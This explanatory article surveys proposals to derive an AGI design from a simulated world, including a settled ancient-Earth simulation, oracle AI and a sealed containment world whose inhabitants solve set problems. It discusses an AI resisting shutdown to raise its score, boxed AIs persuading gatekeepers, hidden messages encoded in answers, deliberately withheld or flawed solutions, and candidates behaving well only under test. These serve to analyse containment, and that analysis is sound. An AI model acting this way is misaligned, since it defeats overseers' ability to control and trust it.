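# Using a simulated universe to choose the design of an AGI

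## What it means to consult a simulated world about AI design

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An AGI is aligned if its goals are the ones its makers would want it to have on reflection. The field of AI alignment looks for ways to build such a system but has no agreed method. Several writers in the field have proposed taking an AGI's design, or the goal to build into it, from a computation that simulates a world, rather than having people design the AGI directly. In some versions, simulated people do the research and send an answer back. In others, the makers test designs inside the simulation, or they only define the simulation mathematically and leave a real AI to reason about what it would output. Many of these proposals are sketches on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI alignment,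 and nobody has carried one out in full.

### Why the goals of an AGI matter

Writers on alignment often describe an AI's goals with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number. An agent, a system that chooses actions for the sake of their outcomes, then picks the action with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action and U(*o*) is the outcome's number.

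The formula does not guarantee sensible numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) discusses an AI that gets its reward from human smiles. Its makers imagine that it will try to make people happy. But a powerful enough AI could get more reward by tearing off people's faces and wiring them into smiles, or by replacing humanity with creatures that don't mind spending their lives happy in a jar.

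Even a dull goal can give an agent reasons to act in ways its makers never intended. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an AI that only makes forecasts and whose utility is the number it gets right. Suppose it gets 1,000 right each day, could run for 100 days, and will be switched off tonight by its operators. If it lets them, it scores 1,000. If it tries to stop them and has a 10% chance of success, its expected score is 0.1 × 100,000 + 0.9 × 1,000, or 10,900, so it has a reason to resist even without any fear of death. More computers and money would also raise its score. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because few goals are easier to reach with fewer resources or after a shutdown. The usual reference for this argument is Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. The argument doesn't apply to a system that doesn't choose actions by their consequences, and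 that exception is much of the appeal of simulation proposals.

### The scheme in four steps

The makers first specify a world by giving its starting state, *s*₀, and a law, *F*, that turns the state at one moment into the state at the next. They then compute *s*₁ = *F*(*s*₀), *s*₂ = *F*(*s*₁), and so on until some stopping condition holds. When it does, they read only the output channel, a part of the simulated world that they picked in advance, such as a file on a simulated computer. Finally, they build what the output describes.

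*Counterfactual Civilization Simulation Version 1.0*, a post from a 2024 application to an alignment research programme, follows these steps almost literally. It proposes placing a group of researchers on a simulated Earth of two billion years ago, letting them found a civilisation, stopping the simulation at an agreed signal and reading out what they have left behind, ideally the code of an aligned AGI.

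The choice of *s*₀ matters most here because it lets the makers ask a counterfactual question, meaning one about what would have happened if one specified thing had been different. Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, writes that simulations which respect the laws of nature and let researchers vary the initial conditions would be a "holy grail" for many kinds of research, since they would give better answers to such questions. In a simulation proposal, the question is what capable people would have concluded about AGI if they had had far more time, or a safer world to work in.

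If the simulation stops only when its inhabitants send a signal, and they die out before sending it, the computation will keep running with nobody left to answer. *CCS Counterfactual Civilization Simulation*, a variant of the same proposal, therefore includes a failure condition as well as a success condition.

### Four roles for a simulation

The proposals differ in how they would use the simulated world. In the most direct version, its inhabitants do the research. The ancient-Earth proposal takes this approach. *What can go wrong with the following protocol for AI containment?* does too, proposing that the inhabitants of a game-like world solve problems that the makers have hidden in it. The makers hope to gain time, since a thousand simulated years could pass in less than a thousand years outside. A simulated civilisation could therefore work on alignment without racing anyone in our world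 to build an AGI.

People outside the simulation can also design the AGI themselves and use the simulated world to test it. They put a candidate design into that world and watch what it does before anyone decides whether to build it. One proposal is to run the candidates in a learned model of the real world; another is to raise AI systems in virtual worlds that hide the existence of their makers. Nobody inside the simulation has to understand alignment, but the makers have to be able to recognise a good result, and the candidate has to behave in reality as it did in the test.

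In a third role, the simulation never has to be run. The digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰ has a definite value although nobody has computed it, and a person can still reason about it, for example by assigning a 50% chance that it is even. The makers can likewise write a simulation as a mathematical expression and instruct an AI to maximise whatever utility function the simulation would output. The AI has to act on its best estimate of that function. This is a formal goal, which an AI can pursue without anyone having computed its value. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a formal goal based on a simulated person's reflection. In QACI, a later proposal, the goal depends on the answers that a past researcher would have given to different questions. The variant of the ancient-Earth proposal also uses a formal goal. It lists two separate tasks: defining a formal goal that leads to good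 outcomes even when a very capable AI pursues it, and building an AI that reliably pursues the goal it receives. A simulation can help only with the first task, so the makers still have to find the AI.

Finally, a predictive model can replace the simulator. Such a model is trained on large amounts of text or other observations and estimates what would follow from a given start. The makers could give it the opening of a document by future alignment researchers and let it continue. This version uses no laws of physics and no explicit state of the world, only a learned guess at the output. In 2008, one reader of Yudkowsky's essay expected a forecasting machine to arrive before a question-answering one, and added that phrasing a question as a forecast would not be trivial.

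### Two assumptions

Every proposal assumes a simulator that is powerful and faithful enough. The exercise behind *Counterfactual Civilization Simulation Version 1.0* assumes the ideal case, in which reality has an exact model that moves in discrete steps, and the makers know the present state of the world and the laws of physics perfectly and can instantly compute anything a computer with finite memory could compute. Nobody has or expects a machine like that. The paper's author offers the plan as a thought experiment and the formal-goal variant as the version for real life.

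How accurate the simulator must be depends on what its makers want to learn. A weather model can produce a realistic winter even though small errors in its starting state grow until it can no longer predict which days it will snow. For a simulated civilisation that does research, a realistic history may be enough, since the makers don't care which of many possible histories they get, but the simulated people must think as real people do. Testing a candidate design is more demanding because the simulator must reproduce whatever features of our world would make the design misbehave, and the makers may not know which features those are.

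The proposals also assume information isolation, the condition that nothing passes between the simulated world and ours except what the designers chose. They differ widely in what they let in. The researchers on the simulated ancient Earth know that they are in a simulation and how to send a message out, while the inhabitants in the containment protocol are told nothing. In the discussion under that post, a critic objected that any method of getting answers from an AI is a form of interaction with it, and that the AI would start to manipulate its makers as soon as it suspected what was going on. The proposer replied that people would read the records only after the simulated world had ended, and that its inhabitants would have had no chance to learn anything about the people reading them.

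Strict physical isolation is impossible. Yudkowsky makes this point about an AI whose goal is to have no effect on the world apart from its answers. A spinning hard drive exerts gravity on the objects around it, and through chaotic dynamics even a tiny pull can grow into a large difference later. An AI that assigns infinite negative utility to any side effect would find every option equally bad, and its behaviour would be undefined. So the isolation assumption has to be about information that somebody on one side could use to influence the other. That assumption is reasonable, but much harder to check than whether a door is sealed.

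### The case for a system that only answers

The idea of getting help from a superhuman system without letting it act is older than the simulation proposals. Its standard form is the oracle, a system that only answers questions. LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The fullest early analysis, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), reviews ways of controlling an oracle and finds considerable difficulties even with so narrow a system. Stuart Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives a shorter version of the argument.

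Part of Armstrong's case is that a machine with no manipulators and no factory has fewer ways to do harm. He also argues that libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists would each build a different "safe" autonomous AI, because each would want to give it their own values, but would all accept the same description of a safe oracle as an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. He measures the difference loosely by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. A whole system of human values takes a very long description, while a safe oracle should take a much shorter one. On this measure, he judges a safe autonomous AI to be many orders of magnitude harder than a safe oracle.

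Armstrong is far less optimistic about the controls themselves. The makers can put the computer in a shielded bunker packed with explosives, but the oracle running on it can still talk to people. He cites role-plays in which Yudkowsky played an AI in a box and persuaded the human gatekeeper to let him out in three of five attempts. Restricting the answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" slows manipulation down, but every further question gives the oracle another chance to pass on a hidden message. The makers can try to keep the oracle ignorant, but each question reveals something about the people who ask it, and an oracle more intelligent than they are could draw conclusions from this without their noticing. Any question the makers put into a simulated world carries the same risk.

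Testing is somewhat more promising. If the makers ask only questions they could eventually solve themselves, and afterwards check a random thousand of the oracle's answers, they can estimate well how far to trust it. This check helps little with an AGI design they could never have worked out. Armstrong calls the whole exercise "generally discouraging" but still recommends directing research on highly intelligent AI towards oracles. He thinks keeping an AI confined and accurate is simpler than making an unconfined one safe, and that confinement gives the makers more tools.

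A simulation seems to improve on an oracle, which is still an AI with motives that somebody has to get right. A computation of physics is just arithmetic on a very large scale and has no motives. If it can produce an AGI design, the makers appear to get that design without having to trust any AI along the way.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, poses most of the problem it is meant to avoid. He says it needs goals in order to decide how to think, although people who propose oracles tend to say they need none. Very few possible strings of text are correct answers to a hard question, so a system that reliably finds them must search hard by choosing good methods, gathering information and perhaps improving its own code. He calls this optimisation, and measures its strength by how small a target the system can hit in a large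 space of possibilities. When a person glances at a watch and says "7:30", answering feels effortless only because the person doesn't see the work that went into the brain and the watch.

Yudkowsky applies the argument to AI design. Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it would take a full general intelligence. By analogy, he calls an oracle "FAI-complete" if it could write, on request, a program for an AI whose every action is "the right thing". FAI stands for Friendly AI, his term for an aligned one. To answer correctly, the oracle must already have a correct grasp of "the right thing", which its makers did not know how to supply. He claims that building such an oracle would take most of the theory needed to build a Friendly AI, not that it would be impossible.

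Armstrong's argument about values still holds for ordinary questions of fact. Communists and libertarians can agree on whether an oracle has predicted an earthquake correctly, but not on whether it has named the right AGI to build, because that depends on the values they disagree about. Armstrong also grants that anyone who could fully solve the problem of an oracle's motives could most likely build a friendly AI directly. The oracle therefore loses much of its advantage when the question is which AGI to build, as it is in simulation proposals.

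Defenders of simulated worlds can reply, as the builder of an oracle cannot, that the law *F* does no searching. It determines each state of the simulated world from the one before, and the simulator doesn't try to pick a good answer from a set of possible ones. The simulator has no goal that gaining computers or avoiding shutdown would serve. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, someone named Shane defended a similar system, which takes in data, updates an enormous probability distribution and halts, after which people consult it. He compared it to a very elaborate version of the compression program gzip, and thought the danger lay in what people would do with it afterwards.

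The reply is right about the simulator itself, but it fails once inhabitants with goals write the answer. A working AGI design is the kind of small target Yudkowsky described. Atoms following simulated laws will not form one by accident, so if the output channel holds a design, someone in the simulated world searched for it and had reasons for putting it there. A reply to Shane in the same thread raises this problem for his passive system. If people ask the system what a typical unfriendly AI would do, it may have to run one to find out, and that AI might find a flaw in the software that confines it, or plant information that manipulates whoever examines the results.

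The difficulty also arises in versions where no inhabitant writes an answer. A candidate design being tested is an agent too, and if it suspects a test, it has reason to behave well until the test is over. Armstrong likewise dismisses traps for a superintelligent oracle because the oracle would recognise them. An AI with a formal goal searches in our world from the start.

*Counterfactual Civilization Simulation Version 1.0* acknowledges part of this. It says the message would probably come from an AGI that the simulated civilisation had built, and concedes that if the civilisation died out or went insane, another species or an unfriendly AGI might write it instead. The simulation's makers would then have code that they couldn't have written, from a writer whose goals they can't inspect. They can choose who starts the work, and a group of known researchers is a better choice than an untested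 AI, as long as those researchers, or successors who share their aims, are still in charge when the message is sent.

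## A simulated civilisation that sends back an AGI design

The ancient-Earth plan began as an answer on a 2024 application to join a project led by Johannes Mayer in SPAR, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. The form asked for a high-level plan that "saves the world with very high probability". The applicant was probably a LessWrong user called Morphism. A shorter post on the same idea, dated 2 May 2024, is listed under that name in *Outer Alignment*, LessWrong's index of posts about giving an AI the right goal.

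### The exercise

Mayer let applicants assume perfect knowledge of a discrete world and a computer that finishes any calculation instantly. Imagining such a computer is useful because a plan that fails even on it shows that its makers lack understanding, which faster chips won't supply. *the tree of ai alignment on arbital*, a guide to an online encyclopedia of alignment concepts, describes an important frontier between what people would and wouldn't know how to do with unlimited computing power. Morphism's *The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) uses a formal goal to answer the objection that nobody could run such simulations in practice.

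Mayer also warned applicants against plans with missing steps. The author then added a rule that forbade telling anyone about the computer, or even asking anyone hypothetical questions about it. Without that rule, the author would have asked experienced alignment researchers what to do. The plan comes close to this by simulating the researchers.

The settlers would include Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, along with enough other people to keep the species going. They would have the offices, laboratories and farms they needed. The author guessed that people in the real world have between 2 and 30 years to solve alignment, and wanted to give a good team far longer.

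### Finding people in a model of particles

The makers' perfect knowledge of the present amounts to a list of particles and their positions. The list doesn't label any particles as "farm" or "Nate Soares", and it covers the whole universe, so even finding Earth takes work. The author proposes gathering everyone and everything in one real place, the vessel, and putting a marker on top that a computer can recognise from the particles alone.

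The marker, which the author calls a flag, is a square grid of chromium and zirconium tiles. Both metals are rare enough that such a grid is unlikely to form naturally, but not too rare to buy with the fortune the computer could earn. The tiles encode data about our planet as ones and zeros. The author suggests using the whole of Wikipedia, but says a few bytes should be enough. When the computer finds the flag, it copies a fixed volume underneath it into the simulation, and the real people can go home. They must be in the vessel at the right moment, but the author's secrecy rule forbids anyone from telling them why.

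The search for the flag uses a distance function, which takes a guess about where the flag is and returns a number that shrinks as the guess improves. A guess has four parts, *q* = (*x*, *τ*, *n*, *m*). *x* is the point in space and time at the flag's top left corner, and *τ* is the direction of time as measured by an observer on Earth, which has to be specified because of relativity. *n* and *m* are unit vectors: *n* points straight out of the flag, and *m* points right along its top edge. Their cross product, *m* × *n*, points down the flag.

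The author ignores quantum physics, treats quarks as the basic particles and builds up from there. A neutron is a place with exactly two down quarks, one up quark and no others within a neutron's radius. A proton has a matching definition, and protons and neutrons that sit close enough together count as the nucleus of an atom. By counting atoms in a volume and dividing by its size, the computer gets a density for each of the 118 elements. It can then score how far a piece of matter is from being the right tile:

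TD(*b*) = Σ |*ρ*(*k*) − *μ*(*b*, *k*)| / *σ*(*b*, *k*), summed over the elements *k* = 1 to 118.

Here *b* is 0 for a zirconium tile and 1 for a chromium one, *ρ*(*k*) is the density of element *k* that the computer finds, and *μ*(*b*, *k*) is the density it should find. The author would measure *σ*(*b*, *k*), the standard deviation, on a sample of real tiles. Dividing by it means that an impurity whose amount varies a lot from tile to tile counts for little. The distance for the whole flag is the sum over its tiles:

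*d*₀(*q*, *p*) = Σ TD(*p*(*i*, *j*)), with each tile's corner at *x* + *i*·*l*·*m* + *j*·*l*·(*m* × *n*).

The table *p* holds the pattern of bits, *l* is the side length of a tile, and *i* and *j* are the column and row indices, starting from zero. The guess with the lowest total should be the flag.

The first version of the formula added up the differences before taking the absolute value, a mistake the author noticed seven hours after posting. A tile with two standard deviations too much iron and two too little chromium would have scored zero, a perfect match. The corrected formula gives it a 4. A smaller problem remains. Many of the 118 elements never appear in a metal tile, so their standard deviation is zero, and the formula divides by it. A small minimum value for *σ* would fix this. The function also has a lowest value whether or not a flag exists, so the computer needs a cutoff above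 which it reports that it found nothing.

The author admits to a much larger gap. The function still has no protection against forged flags, which is why it is called *d*₀ rather than *d*. A superintelligence elsewhere in the universe could build the same grid on top of its own vessel, and nothing would make the computer select ours instead. If it selected the forgery, the makers would fill their simulated Earth with settlers they never chose. A longer pattern would make a coincidental match less likely, but a forger could copy it just as exactly. The makers care about the people underneath the tiles, but the distance function scores only the tiles. Arbital's *AI alignment* illustrates this general difficulty with someone who tries to teach an AI what a glove is and instead teaches it "anything that depresses the glove-labeling button".

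The author tentatively suggests adding the distances to nearby galaxies. That would exclude forgers in remote parts of the universe, but excluding a forger in our own galaxy would take a finer test. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across and the Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so moving from one end of the Milky Way to the other changes the distance to Andromeda by 4% at most. Makers with perfect knowledge could measure that distance precisely enough. They could also put up the flag and take the copy on the same day. Light from the flag would have travelled less than a light day by then, so a distant forger would have had to predict the flag without seeing it. It seems that careful work could close this gap. QACI, the goal that depends on a past researcher's answers, has a similar difficulty, and *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* lists posts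 on its "blob location problem".

### The simulated Earth

Once the vessel has been copied, the computer runs the physics backwards for two billion years and places the vessel on the Earth of that time. This assumes, though Mayer did not list it, that every state of the world has only one possible predecessor. If two different states led to the same next state, the computer could not tell which one had occurred. The known laws of physics do seem to be reversible in this way if one leaves out quantum measurement, as Mayer does. An exact reconstruction would also need the light that has left Earth since then, which is now spread over billions of light years. But the makers don't need an exact reconstruction, because any habitable planet with nobody on it would do.

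The author picked the date as the earliest with enough oxygen, but it is probably too early. Most geochemical estimates put oxygen at that time below a tenth of today's level, and people have trouble living permanently with less than about half. The makers could choose a later date or add oxygen to the air, since they set the starting state.

From then on the computer simulates only a sphere around the Sun, so that distant aliens and superintelligences can't interfere. The author worries that this might break something, for instance if the gravity of our galaxy's central black hole mattered or if cosmic rays somehow kept the Sun from exploding. Neither is a real danger, because the Sun balances its own gravity against the pressure of its heat, and the rest of the galaxy pulls on the Sun and the planets almost equally. The settlers would have a night sky without stars, and perhaps three billion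 years before the Sun grew too bright for life on Earth. The author would like to give them longer, and considers adding an artificial source of usable energy.

The makers use a check-in to monitor whether the civilisation is alive. If fewer than a set number of photons in a chosen radio band leave the atmosphere over a hundred years, the computer stops and returns an error message with a few snapshots of the vessel's landing site. The makers set the number too high for the planet's own heat and reflected sunlight to reach. This rules out one of the author's two worries, that the settlers die out and some later species writes the message, because evolving such a species would take far more than a century of radio silence. It does little about the other, an unfriendly AGI, because an AI that had taken over could easily keep a transmitter running.

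When the settlers have an answer, they build a second vessel under a flag with a different pattern, which the makers agreed on beforehand. The computer finds the vessel, stops and reads out its contents. The author expects these to include at least the code for an AGI that would improve itself and carry out one decisive act to make the world safe. The settlers might add scans of their own brains so they could join us afterwards. If aligned AGI turned out to be impossible, they might send a more ordinary plan for preventing a dangerous one, or instructions for building a civilisation like theirs.

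### Whether the settlers' values would last

The makers choose the settlers for their judgement, but the settlers may not be the people who send the answer. If 500 people land and their numbers grow by 1% a year, they would need about a thousand years, or forty generations, to reach ten million, and an economy that can make its own advanced computer chips probably takes more people than that. The founders could work on theory with the machines they brought until those wore out. If they sent their answer within their own lifetimes, it would come from the people the makers chose, but the makers would have gained only perhaps fifty years beyond the 2 to 30 that the author thinks we have. The plan is attractive because it offers far more time than that, but using that time would mean getting the answer from the founders' distant descendants.

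Those descendants might still want what the founders wanted. In *All of Morphism's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum comments and replies, Morphism puts a 60% probability on the view that almost everyone would arrive at nearly the same values given enough rationality and a good enough decision theory. Morphism deliberately includes hard cases such as Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency exchange founder imprisoned for fraud. If the view is true, drift in values does little harm as long as the civilisation keeps getting more rational.

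Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about these questions on LessWrong, disagrees. He thinks a person's values may depend on their circumstances, so someone who lives in a normal society might want different things once they held power over the universe. He says the young, idealistic Mao should not have trusted his later self. Rather than rely on any one person's reflection, he would have people design a social process that most of them could justifiably trust, and aim an AI at its results. A civilisation of researchers is closer to this idea than a single simulated person would be. But its members would know that their message could decide the future of another world, which is the kind of power he distrusts. In case values don't converge, Morphism falls back on the claim that alignment researchers tend to be altruistic and care about everyone. That supports choosing them as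 founders, but it is not evidence about the values of the fortieth generation.

Institutions can drift even when their members mean well. Morphism argues that a large company can be indifferent to catastrophic risk although every employee has reason to care about it, because internal pressures reward attention to the next quarter. A user called Viliam replied that organisations also select people whose sincere beliefs happen to suit the mission. The simulated civilisation would have no quarterly profits, but it would presumably have an institute for finishing an AGI design, and people who believed that a safe design was possible and nearly ready would be more likely to join and rise in it. After a few centuries, its members could all be honest but overly optimistic.

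The makers could avoid most of this by restarting. They would simulate the founders for forty years, put their notes into a fresh copy of the original vessel and run it again, as often as they liked. Each round would begin with the same people at the same age. QACI also relies on a chain of short runs. The author sees needing only one run as an advantage of the civilisation, since mistakes and harmful ideas can pass from one run to the next in a chain. But if computing power were no constraint, the chain seems better, because the makers would know who was writing at every stage.

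### What extra time can and cannot do

More time helps if alignment is hard in the way that a long proof is hard. People who don't have to publish or raise money can follow an idea for decades and give it up without embarrassment. Time helps less with questions that depend on what people value, since people might still disagree after a thousand years of discussion. The author also admits that the problem may have no solution.

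Anyone in the simulated world who knows the agreed pattern can build an output vessel, and the first one ends the simulation, so the longer the simulation runs, the more likely it is that someone ends it too early. If there were a 1% chance each century that some impatient or fanatical group would do so, the chance that the simulation was still running after 10,000 years would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 50,000 years it would be under 1%. The 1% figure is invented, but any steady risk compounds in the same way. The settlers would presumably know that sending the message stops their world. People who care about their grandchildren would have a strong reason to delay, so the group that finally sends it may well be one that cares less. The brain scans might make the decision easier, provided the settlers trusted people they had never met to run them.

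### An AI at the other end

The author expects a friendly AGI to write the message. For that to happen, the simulated civilisation must already have solved the alignment problem in its own world, perhaps at its first attempt. In notes on the exercise, the author says that the plan leaves all the "hard problems" of alignment to the simulated civilisation, and asks whether this was cheating. The author thinks it wasn't, because alignment is so hard that an unusual approach is fair. Delegating a hard problem is reasonable, but here it is also close to the missing step that Mayer warned applicants about.

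A civilisation that failed might not fall silent. An unfriendly AGI that wanted influence beyond its own world would have a strong reason to build the output vessel, with the right pattern and something inside that looked like an answer. If every such AI did this, the makers would learn almost nothing about who had sent a message from the fact that it arrived. Let *p* be the chance that the civilisation gets alignment right, given that it builds an AGI. Then *p* is also the chance that a message from an AGI is safe to follow, and the radio check-in does not raise it. An unfriendly AI that cared only about its own world would instead keep transmitting forever, so the makers would also need a time limit.

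A commenter who is apparently Morphism gives a reason to worry less about such an AI. In the discussion under *all we need is a pointer*, the original title of Morphism's post on formal goals, the commenter argues that an AGI would probably be more rational relative to its intelligence than people are, and therefore much less likely than a powerful human to destroy everything we value. The commenter is 60% confident in this, would not want to stake the fate of the universe on it, and makes an exception for AIs that somebody has "conjured in a simulation". It isn't clear whether that exception covers an AI that simulated people train in the ordinary way, but anyone who builds the design from the output vessel is making the bet that the commenter declines.

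The author's summary goes straight from reading the instructions to carrying them out. The makers might hope to catch a bad design by examining it first, but the author expects the senders to be far more intelligent than the person reading the message. *the tree of ai alignment on arbital* includes the idea that an advanced agent can win in ways that people cannot understand in advance, and a flaw that such an agent planted would be hard for the makers to find. They could demand a mathematical proof and check it with a simple program. They would then have to understand the theorem but not the design. However, a theorem stating that an AI is aligned needs an exact definition of "aligned", which nobody had at the start.

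They could also repeat the simulation with many groups of settlers. In a LessWrong discussion about philosophy, a commenter suggested storing the conclusions of many civilisations in a secure database and using simple algorithms to look for patterns in them, because reading them directly might be harmful. The same could work here. If 900 of 1,000 civilisations independently arrived at the same theory of alignment, that would be evidence for it, though weaker if they all began with the same founders and books.

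The most useful check might be the simulated world's history. The makers have a complete record of it, so in principle they could look up who built the output vessel and whether people or an AI were in charge at the time. Builders of an ordinary oracle have no comparable record. But the record is a list of particles, so the makers would need to define "in charge" in terms of quarks, which would be difficult given that even finding a grid of metal tiles took most of a page of formulas.

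### A civilisation without competitors

The best reply to these objections is that *p* only has to be higher than our own chance of getting alignment right, not close to 1, and the settlers would have large advantages. They would arrive knowing the danger, on a planet with no AI companies, no rival governments and no chips except those they had brought. The author expects them to reason and coordinate better than we do and not to rush into AGI. They could put off building one for ten thousand years without making anyone outside wait, because the computation takes no time there. In QACI, by contrast, the simulated researcher lives in the modern world, where somebody else might launch a dangerous AI while he is still thinking.

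This reply is strong for the first few generations, when the settlers are few and live under one set of rules. It weakens as they multiply, because a planet of many millions is likely to have factions and eventually its own race to build an AGI. So the advantage would be greatest while the settlers could not yet build an AGI, and might shrink as they became able to.

The settlers could avoid this problem by never building an AGI. The author expects an AGI to write the message, but the plan works without one. The settlers could keep advanced computers illegal, work on theory and send a textbook with a design that nobody had run. Then no AI could have taken over and written the message itself. But the makers would be the first to switch the design on, and their only evidence that it would behave as intended would be the settlers' arguments. The makers could ask for this arrangement in the documents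 they load into the vessel, but they could not enforce it once the simulation had started.

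## A sealed simulated society that works on set problems

The settlers on the simulated ancient Earth would know who sent them, what the simulation's makers wanted and how to contact them. That knowledge would help the settlers' descendants, or an AI that had replaced them, deceive the makers if they wanted to. An older proposal keeps the inhabitants ignorant of these things. ZoltanBerrigomo posted it on LessWrong on 11 January 2016 under the title *What can go wrong with the following protocol for AI containment?* Under this protocol, the makers never communicate with the inhabitants and read nothing from the simulated world until it has ended.

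### Food for factors

The post opens with the question of whether a god who was bad at mathematics could have created our universe so that we would make discoveries for him. People are already in a similar position. We can build crude simulated worlds, such as the online game World of Warcraft, but we don't know a fast way to find the prime factors of a large number. The idea is therefore less absurd than it sounds, even though anyone able to build a universe should be able to check whether a number is prime.

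The proposed world resembles that game. A trained neural network about as complex as a human mind controls each of its humans and orcs. The land doesn't produce enough food for them, but they can get more from pebbles that wash up from the sea. Each black pebble carries a digit, a multiplication sign or an equals sign. Red pebbles carry longer strings, including the numbers to be factored. If somebody lays out "2 × 3 =" in black pebbles and puts a red "6" at the end, the pebbles crack open and release enough food to feed a village for a year. A false equation such as "2 × 3 = 5" does nothing, and the pebbles can't be opened any other way.

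Longer factorisations release more food, and each repetition of the same one releases 1% less than the last. By the 460th use, "2 × 3 = 6" yields about a hundredth of what it did at first, so the inhabitants can't live on repeated answers for long. The numbers on the red pebbles also gradually get longer. The author compares the scheme to a genetic algorithm, a search method that tries many variants, keeps the best and varies those again. After a few million simulated years, the makers would open the records. If a factoring method exists whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number's length, the author expects the inhabitants to have found it.

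The author uses factoring only as an example, and suggests that the makers could build harder problems into the physics of the simulated world, much as the Schrödinger equation is part of ours.

### Deleting everything except the answer

The records of such a long history would be risky to read if any of the inhabitants had guessed that somebody would read them. One commenter suggested that the inhabitants might pretend to have run out of time, or leave a factoring method with subtle mistakes that made it fail on very large numbers. The makers might then run the world again for longer, and by that point the inhabitants would have found a way to communicate with the people who inspect the records.

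The author answered with a stricter version. Before the simulation starts, the makers choose one problem, in this case a second-order differential equation (an equation involving the acceleration of a changing quantity). After a million simulated years, a program searches the simulated world for any piece of paper with a solution on it and checks it. The program shows the makers a correct solution, if there is one, and deletes everything else before anybody can look. The author then challenged readers to explain how even a superintelligence could take over the real world through this output channel, assuming the code had no bugs.

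A commenter had proposed something similar, with a series of 100 puzzles. Solving any of the first 55 makes the inhabitants rich. Number 56 is the one the makers care about, and solving it stops the world without warning and prints the solution. The remaining 44 exist only to keep the inhabitants from realising that number 56 is the end. Unlike whoever sends the message on the simulated Earth, nobody here knows what will stop the world, so nobody has a reason to hurry the ending or put it off.

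One way to judge these versions is by how much the inhabitants control what the makers read. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one set of prime factors, so if the program prints them from smallest to largest, the inhabitants control only whether the answer appears, which is a single bit of information. A differential equation gives them more control because there are many ways to write the same solution. They could write *x* + *x* instead of 2*x*, and twenty such choices could encode any one of about a million hidden messages. The makers could prevent this by having the program rewrite every solution in a standard form. In the version with 100 puzzles, the inhabitants also influence when the world stops, so the makers would have to hide the stopping time from themselves or use a fixed running time instead.

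The remaining bit is the choice to stay silent. A group that wanted a longer run could destroy every correct solution it found. This becomes pointless if the makers fix the number of runs in advance and keep to it whatever comes out.

The author also suggests finishing each run in under a second of real time, given a fast enough computer, so that nobody has time to respond if the inhabitants plead for help. They might do so once they suspected they were in a simulation, and people who heard them might give in.

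All of this assumes that the software has no flaws. The author hoped to guarantee this with program-checking tools, but several commenters thought nobody could do so for such a complex world.

### What a Newtonian world reveals

The deletion program controls what gets out, but not what the inhabitants can learn about us. The author at first thought they could learn nothing. An inhabitant whose every experiment is explained by Newton's laws might come to believe that somebody built their world to make them solve second-order differential equations. The world outside might also follow Newton's laws, or it might follow general relativity, or a law in which force is proportional to the rate at which acceleration changes. It might or might not have electromagnetism. A superintelligence in the inhabitant's position could list more possibilities but, the author argued, would have no evidence for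 choosing among them.

The author similarly argued that World of Warcraft feels the same to an orc whether it runs on a PC or a Mac. If the computer slows to half speed, the orc's thoughts slow down as much as the falling apples do, so the orc notices nothing. A commenter who had suggested that the inhabitants might detect changes in speed accepted this, except where such changes affected rounding errors. Rounding could reveal something about the computer even at a constant speed. Computers commonly store numbers with 53 binary digits of precision, or about 16 decimal digits. Inhabitants with good enough instruments might find that positions in their world come in tiny steps whose sizes are powers of two, and guess that the makers' machines use binary.

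The same commenter had a better objection to the Newtonian argument. The inhabitants know more than the laws of their own world. They also know that the real universe can produce intelligent beings, and that those beings chose to simulate this world rather than another. Probability theory shows why this matters. Let *R* be a hypothesis about the physics of the real universe and *L* the laws that the inhabitants observe. Then

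P(*R* | *L*) ∝ P(*R*) × P(makers | *R*) × P(*L* | makers, *R*),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(*R*) is how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with. P(makers | *R*) is the chance that a universe of that kind produces anyone who builds simulations, and the last factor is the chance that such makers would choose the laws *L*.

The inhabitants learn nothing about *R* only if the product of the last two factors is the same for every hypothesis. To use made-up numbers, suppose they start with two hypotheses that seem equally likely, one with roughly Newtonian physics and one with the stranger law about changes in acceleration. If the Newtonian universe is ten times as likely to produce makers, and its makers are five times as likely to build a Newtonian world because they know that physics best, the odds become 50 to 1 in favor of the Newtonian universe.

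The author conceded that this point undermined much of the argument and that nobody could assume intelligent beings would arise under the stranger law. The author then made a narrower claim, that the inhabitants can do no harm, whatever they work out, if the makers see only an automatically verified answer to a question chosen in advance.

The concession could have gone further, because the pebble world reveals much more than Newton's laws. Pebbles that carry decimal digits and turn into food when somebody does arithmetic are hard to explain without a designer. Since longer factorisations yield more food, the inhabitants could also infer that the designer wants those most, and perhaps that the designer can't find them alone.

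The design of the inhabitants is another source of information about us and our world. The author prefers orcs to uploads, computer copies of human brains, because an upload would already know a lot about human psychology and our physics. But orcs whose neural networks were trained on human writing would also start out with a detailed picture of how people think. Networks that evolved from scratch inside the game would know much less about us.

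### That Alien Message

The author considered Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* the closest thing to the proposal that had already appeared on LessWrong. Yudkowsky published it in May 2008 to show how much a very intelligent reader could infer from very little data. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One day stars start to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second, and people record the changes as ones and zeros. The changes stop after about a month and a half, when people have recorded 4,194,304 bits.

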